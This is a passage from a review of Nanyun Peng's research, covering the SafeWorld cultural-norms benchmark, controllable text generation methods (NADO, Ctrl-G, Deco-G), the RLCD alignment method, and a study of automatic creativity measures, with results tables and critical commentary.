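None of this shows that regard scores or similar measures predict harm to people. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), which measures how far a model's choice of stereotypes shifts with context, explicitly makes no such claim and presents its test as a screening tool. The evidence that biased output can influence people is stronger. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of how gender bias passes from models into students' writing, cites one paper reporting that biased writing assistants shifted users'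 attitudes and another reporting that biased hiring recommendations altered human decisions. Researchers would still need to connect the size of such effects to models' scores.

### SafeWorld

Most of these tests look for unequal treatment of groups, but a good answer to some questions depends on where the user is. A green hat is a harmless gift in many countries but an offensive one in China, where it suggests that the wearer's partner is unfaithful. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a project with Peng and Chang, tested whether models account for such norms and for local laws.

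The team had GPT-4-turbo propose 100 guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, then add variations for particular regions and ethnic groups. Language models checked the guidelines, and annotators from the places concerned checked them again. The resulting database held 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 laws or policies. From it the team produced 2,342 test questions, each calling for one of four responses:

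- If the situation breaks a norm or law in a named place, the model should point this out.
- If no place is named, it should cover the main places where the behaviour would cause trouble.
- If the user wants to rank cultures or impose one group's rules on another, it should decline.
- If nothing is wrong, it should simply help, without a needless warning.

One score records whether the model gave the right type of response. Two others compare the guidelines it mentioned with those in the database. Coverage is the share of expected guidelines that appear in the answer, and faithfulness is the share of guidelines in the answer that were expected. Because a model can mention a real guideline that the database lacks, a fourth score, factuality, measures the share of guidelines in the answer that another model, Command-R, could verify online.

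Yin and colleagues then trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of alignment that learns from pairs of good and bad answers. They built 45,746 pairs. In 26,382 of them the bad answer was the wrong type of response, and in the rest it cited the wrong norm or law. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)])

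where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. The team excluded training questions about guidelines that appeared in the test.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right response type |
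|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before this training | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.521 | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.560 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| SafeWorldLM (after training) | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |

Before training, every model chose the right type of response little more often than the 25% expected from random guessing. SafeWorldLM did so 47% of the time. It beat GPT-4o on all four measures, though GPT-4-turbo scored slightly higher on faithfulness. Its gap in coverage between Western and non-Western countries was 0.030, compared with 0.091 for GPT-4o. Training only on bad answers with the wrong response type led to a higher type score than training only on those with the wrong norms (0.516 versus 0.392), but lower factuality (0.564 versus 0.676).

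GPT-4-turbo was used at almost every stage, including to draft the guidelines, write the questions and help score the answers. SafeWorldLM was also trained on questions from the same process, which probably gave it an advantage over models that had not been trained on the format. The human evaluation is therefore the more independent evidence. Annotators from nine countries compared answers to 160 questions, and SafeWorldLM's win rate was 18–20% higher than GPT-4o's for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

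## Controlling what language models write, and judging its creativity

SafeWorld changed a model's answers by retraining it. Peng has also worked on controlling stories and other open-ended writing, either by having the system write a plan first or by adjusting the probability of each token as the model writes.

### Planning a story first

In *Plan-and-Write*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2019) built a system that takes a title and writes a five-sentence story, guided by a storyline of five words, one for each sentence. To get training examples, they used a keyword program to pick the most important word from each sentence in a corpus of 98,161 five-sentence stories. For a story called "The Bike Accident", the words were "Carrie, bike, sneak, nervous, leg". The "static" version of the system planned the whole storyline before writing the story, while the "dynamic" version chose each word just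 before writing its sentence.

Human judges compared stories for 300 titles. They preferred the static version to a similar system without a plan by 40.9% to 34.2%, and to the dynamic version by 50.1% to 30.1%. Planning helped most in keeping the story on topic (38.5% to 16.3%), but the judges' overall preferences depended about twice as much on coherence, and on interest, as on staying on topic.

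Researchers kept using planning to generate stories after larger models replaced the small networks of 2019. *Re3* (2022), which Peng wrote with Yang, Klein and Tian, prompted GPT-3 for a setting, characters and a numbered outline, then reused them in the prompts for each passage. *STORYTELLER* (2025) also sets plot points before writing.

### NADO: steering each token

Even with a plan, a model that writes from left to right can fail to meet a strict requirement, for example by reaching the end of a sentence before it has included a required word. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this problem, called NADO, in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*.

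The "oracle" is any yes-or-no test of a finished text, such as a program that checks for keywords or a classifier that detects formal language. On its own, such a test gives no guidance about the next token. NADO therefore estimates R, the probability that a partial text will end up passing if the language model continues as usual. It then changes the model's probability p for each possible next token to

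q(token) = p(token) × R(text with the token) / R(text before the token)

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2. The text has a 0.1 chance of passing after A and a 0.6 chance after B. The overall chance of passing before the choice is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The new probability of A is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.20 = 0.4, and that of B is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.20 = 0.6. B is now more likely than A, but A remains possible because some texts that continue from A pass.

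If R is exact, this rule produces only passing texts and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. The effect is the same as generating a huge number of texts and keeping those that pass, but without having to discard any.

Calculating R exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so NADO trains a small network to estimate it. The language model writes sample texts, the oracle marks each one pass or fail, and the network learns to predict that result from each partial version of the text. The language model does not change. A second part of the training pushes the estimate of R before a choice to equal the weighted average of the estimates after it, as 0.20 does in the example.

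An inaccurate R breaks the method. If the network put B's chance of passing at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the two tokens would look equally promising, so their probabilities would stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and the method would have no effect. If it overrated a token that cannot lead to a passing text, the model could write a text that fails. Small errors can also accumulate. When every estimate is within a factor δ of the true value, the gap between the actual and ideal distributions (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) is below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the estimates are also consistent, the limit falls to 2 ln δ for a text of any length.

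Training is hardest when the original model's texts almost never pass, because there are then few successes to train the network on. Meng and colleagues therefore used a partly trained network to steer the sampling towards passing texts, then reweighted the samples to correct for the steering. They tried this on CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model must write a sentence containing given concepts, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". A version of GPT-2 that received no information about the concepts covered 8.5% of them. First training the network on successful examples raised this to 79.7%, and full NADO training raised it to 96.1%.

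With a GPT-2 model that did receive the concepts, NADO raised coverage from 87.0% to 97.1%. BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human-written sentences, rose from 23.5 to 30.8. Human judges' ratings improved less, from 2.37 to 2.47 on a three-point scale, and the judges rated human-written sentences 2.56.

NADO is also limited by the quality of its oracle. In a test on translating casual Spanish speech into formal English, it beat an earlier method, FUDGE, on BLEU (21.0 to 18.0) and slightly on a classifier's formality score (0.53 to 0.51). But for one sentence, the only change NADO made to the original translation was to capitalise the first letter. *DiNADO* (2023), a later paper that Peng co-wrote, corrected flaws in the network's design.

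### Ctrl-G: calculating the chances

Ctrl-G, which Peng developed with Van den Broeck and others, replaces NADO's learned estimate with a calculation. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. It works in four steps:

1. A hidden Markov model (HMM) learns to imitate samples of the language model's writing. An HMM moves through a series of hidden states, and each state sets the probabilities of the current token and of the next state. It writes much worse than the language model, but a program can efficiently add up the probabilities of all its possible continuations.
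2. The user's requirement becomes a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text token by token and keeps track of progress. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete.
3. Working backwards from the end of the text, a program calculates the chance of success for every combination of HMM state and automaton state.
4. As the language model writes, Ctrl-G multiplies its probability for each token by the HMM's chance of success after that token, then rescales the results to add up to one.

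The last step applies NADO's rule with the HMM's figure in place of R. Unlike NADO, Ctrl-G guarantees that the text meets the requirement, because the automaton tracks progress exactly and any token that makes success impossible gets a probability of zero. A poor HMM can make the writing awkward but cannot make it violate the requirement. The method suits requirements about words, phrases, their order and length, but politeness or truth would be much harder to express as an automaton.

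Other tools also block tokens that would break a rule, but they don't adjust the probabilities of the remaining tokens. One such tool, when asked for a sentence ending "in the park", attached the phrase to unrelated text. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park", because the HMM had raised the probability of words that lead naturally to that ending.

On CommonGen, all of Ctrl-G's sentences contained every required concept, compared with 88.8% of NADO's. The main test was to suggest text that continued a story or filled a gap in one. Zhang and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and added an HMM with about 2 billion. The suggestions had to meet requirements on key phrases, length or both. Human raters scored the writing quality from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements.

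| Task | System | Average quality | Met requirements | Met them with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% |
| Continuation | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Filling a gap | GPT-3.5 | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| Filling a gap | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Filling a gap | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often ignored the requirements. The comparison probably understates what a user could get from GPT-4. The team generated 128 candidates from each system and kept the most probable one, but a simple program could instead have picked candidates with the right words and length. Both GPT models are also now old.

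### Deco-G: separating format from problem solving

People often ask a model to solve a problem and present the answer in a fixed format for another program to read. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) argued that combining the two in one prompt can make the model worse at solving the problem. The paper's method, Deco-G, gives the language model only the problem and leaves the format to a separate module based on Ctrl-G's HMM and automaton. The model can reason freely until the module steers it towards a phrase such as "The final answer is".

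Ctrl-G did not work well for this without changes. Its HMM had learned from text the language model wrote without instructions, so Deng and colleagues trained a new HMM on over a million responses to 1,000 instructions. They also simplified the automaton for templates with several blanks and sped up the calculation by using only the most probable 5% of the HMM's states. Deco-G took 1.67 times as long per token as ordinary generation, compared with 3.49 times for Ctrl-G.

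Every Deco-G answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had the right format. The table compares Deco-G's accuracy with that of the same models when the prompt also specified the format, either as an ordinary sentence or as JSON, a standard data format.

| Model | Sentence format in prompt | JSON format in prompt | Ctrl-G | Deco-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 51.8% | 61.6% | 85.2% |
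| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 74.8% | 84.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5% | 61.4% | 88.7% | 91.7% |

The low JSON scores are weaker evidence of worse reasoning than they appear, because only 64.7% of Llama's JSON answers had the right format. If malformed answers were counted as wrong, about 80% of the valid answers were correct, close to Llama's score with the sentence format. Qwen3's accuracy was 90.6% when another tool forced it to produce JSON. Deco-G's gains were also small on event extraction, at most 0.9 F1 points over the best alternative.

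### Writing by insertion

Insertion-based models, the subject of Peng's CAREER award, can start with the required words and build a sentence around them, instead of writing from left to right, so none is left out. Her group's InsNet (2022) included all the required words in each of the three tests that Meng and colleagues reported. But its BLEU-4 score on CommonGen was only 18.7, compared with 30.8 for NADO. InsNet had to keep the words in the form and order given, while a left-to-right model could change "look" to "looked" or rearrange the words.

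### RLCD: alignment from paired prompts

Peng also contributed to *RLCD*, an alignment method that needs no human labels (Yang, Klein et al., 2023; published at ICLR 2024). Kevin Yang led the project. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. To avoid the cost of human labels, some developers have a language model compare the answers instead, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). But two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the labels can be unreliable.

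RLCD makes the answers differ from the start by writing two versions of each prompt. The versions are as similar as possible, except that one encourages a quality and the other discourages it, for example by describing the assistant's reply as harmless or harmful. The model answers both, and RLCD automatically labels the answer to the encouraging prompt as better. It then trains a preference model on these pairs and uses that model for reinforcement learning as usual.

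Yang and colleagues used this method to train LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, to be harmless, to be helpful and to write story outlines. Each task had about 40,000 prompts, and either LLaMA-7B or the larger LLaMA-30B wrote the paired answers. For each task, people compared 200 outputs with those of RLAIF, and GPT-4 compared 1,000. The people scored both outputs in each pair, with the two scores adding up to nine.

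| Task | Source of paired answers | Human scores, RLCD–RLAIF | GPT-4 preferred RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 5.62–3.38 | 84.8% |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 5.88–3.12 | 85.4% |
| Story outlines | LLaMA-7B | 5.97–3.03 | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 4.71–4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 4.51–4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | LLaMA-30B | 4.76–4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD's advantage was large with the 7B model and mostly disappeared with the 30B model, which was better at judging answers. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, RLCD's preference model agreed with them 52.4% of the time with data from the 7B model and 55.9% with data from the 30B model, little better than chance. RLAIF's preference model agreed less often, at 35.6% and 45.7%.

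Later methods changed both the labelling and the training. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) kept the paired prompts but also had the model score the answers, because the "good" prompt does not always produce the better one. It also replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, the simpler method that SafeWorld used. Some later work, such as RubricEM (2026), still uses reinforcement learning, with more detailed judging.

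### Four measures of creativity

People slightly preferred RLCD's story outlines with 30B data, while GPT-4 clearly preferred RLAIF's. If automatic judges and people disagree about creative work, it is hard to know whether a model is becoming more creative. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, a study with Peng, tested four common automatic measures:

- Perplexity is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Higher values supposedly indicate more creativity.
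- The Creativity Index is based on the share of words in a text that do not belong to phrases found in a large collection of web text.
- Syntactic templates are common sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner–noun–verb. Fewer of them suggest more original sentence structure.
- An AI judge, here Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the text against written criteria.

The team assembled creative and uncreative examples in three fields. For writing, they compared 150 human-written plot synopses with 150 from language models. For problem solving, they compared 573 unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional solutions. For research ideas, they used 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR 2024, grouped by reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation. Each pair of figures below lists the supposedly more creative set first.

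| Measure | Writing | Problem solving | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Texts with a common template | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| AI judge's score | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No measure worked in all three fields. Human synopses scored clearly better on the Creativity Index, while machine-written ones had slightly higher perplexity. On problem solving, the template measure gave a difference in the wrong direction, and only the AI judge showed a clear difference in the right one. But the AI judge could not tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

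The measures that worked for writing reflected wording more than ideas. Language models often introduced a plot twist by saying that someone's life "takes a turn when" something happens. The Creativity Index also depended on its settings. With one collection of web text, the gap between human and machine synopses was 0.22 when the index counted only five-word phrases, but 0.09 when it averaged over lengths from five to eleven words.

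The AI judge was unstable. It contradicted itself on about 20% of solutions when "conventional" in the question was changed to "unconventional", and three runs on the same item agreed only 40% of the time. When Lu and colleagues counted a synopsis as creative only if the judge gave it at least four out of five for both logic and originality, just three of the 300 qualified. For research papers, the judge's contribution scores had a correlation of only 0.159 with human reviewers' scores.

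The team also tried its own measure, based on how far apart in meaning a text's main concepts were. Conventional and unconventional solutions had the same average score, 0.402.

The study's labels were also imperfect, because a human synopsis is not necessarily more creative than a machine's, and conferences reject papers for reasons other than a lack of novelty. When annotators chose the more creative text from sample pairs, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Some of the measures' apparent failures may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

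Anyone claiming that one model is more creative than another therefore needs to specify the kind of task and the measure. A high Creativity Index is evidence of unusual phrasing, not of a new idea. Researchers continue to study these problems. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) examines perplexity, the Creativity Index, templates and two other measures. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) separates tests of writing, problem solving and the generation of ideas.

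On her homepage, Peng describes her ultimate goal as AI that can "assist, collaborate, and inspire". The four measures score finished texts, so even a reliable one would not show whether a system helps the person working with it. The Ctrl-G experiment came closer because it tested suggestions for stories in progress, but its raters were not the writers. Testing whether creative AI makes a good companion would require studying people as they use it, including whether they produce better work and want to keep using it.
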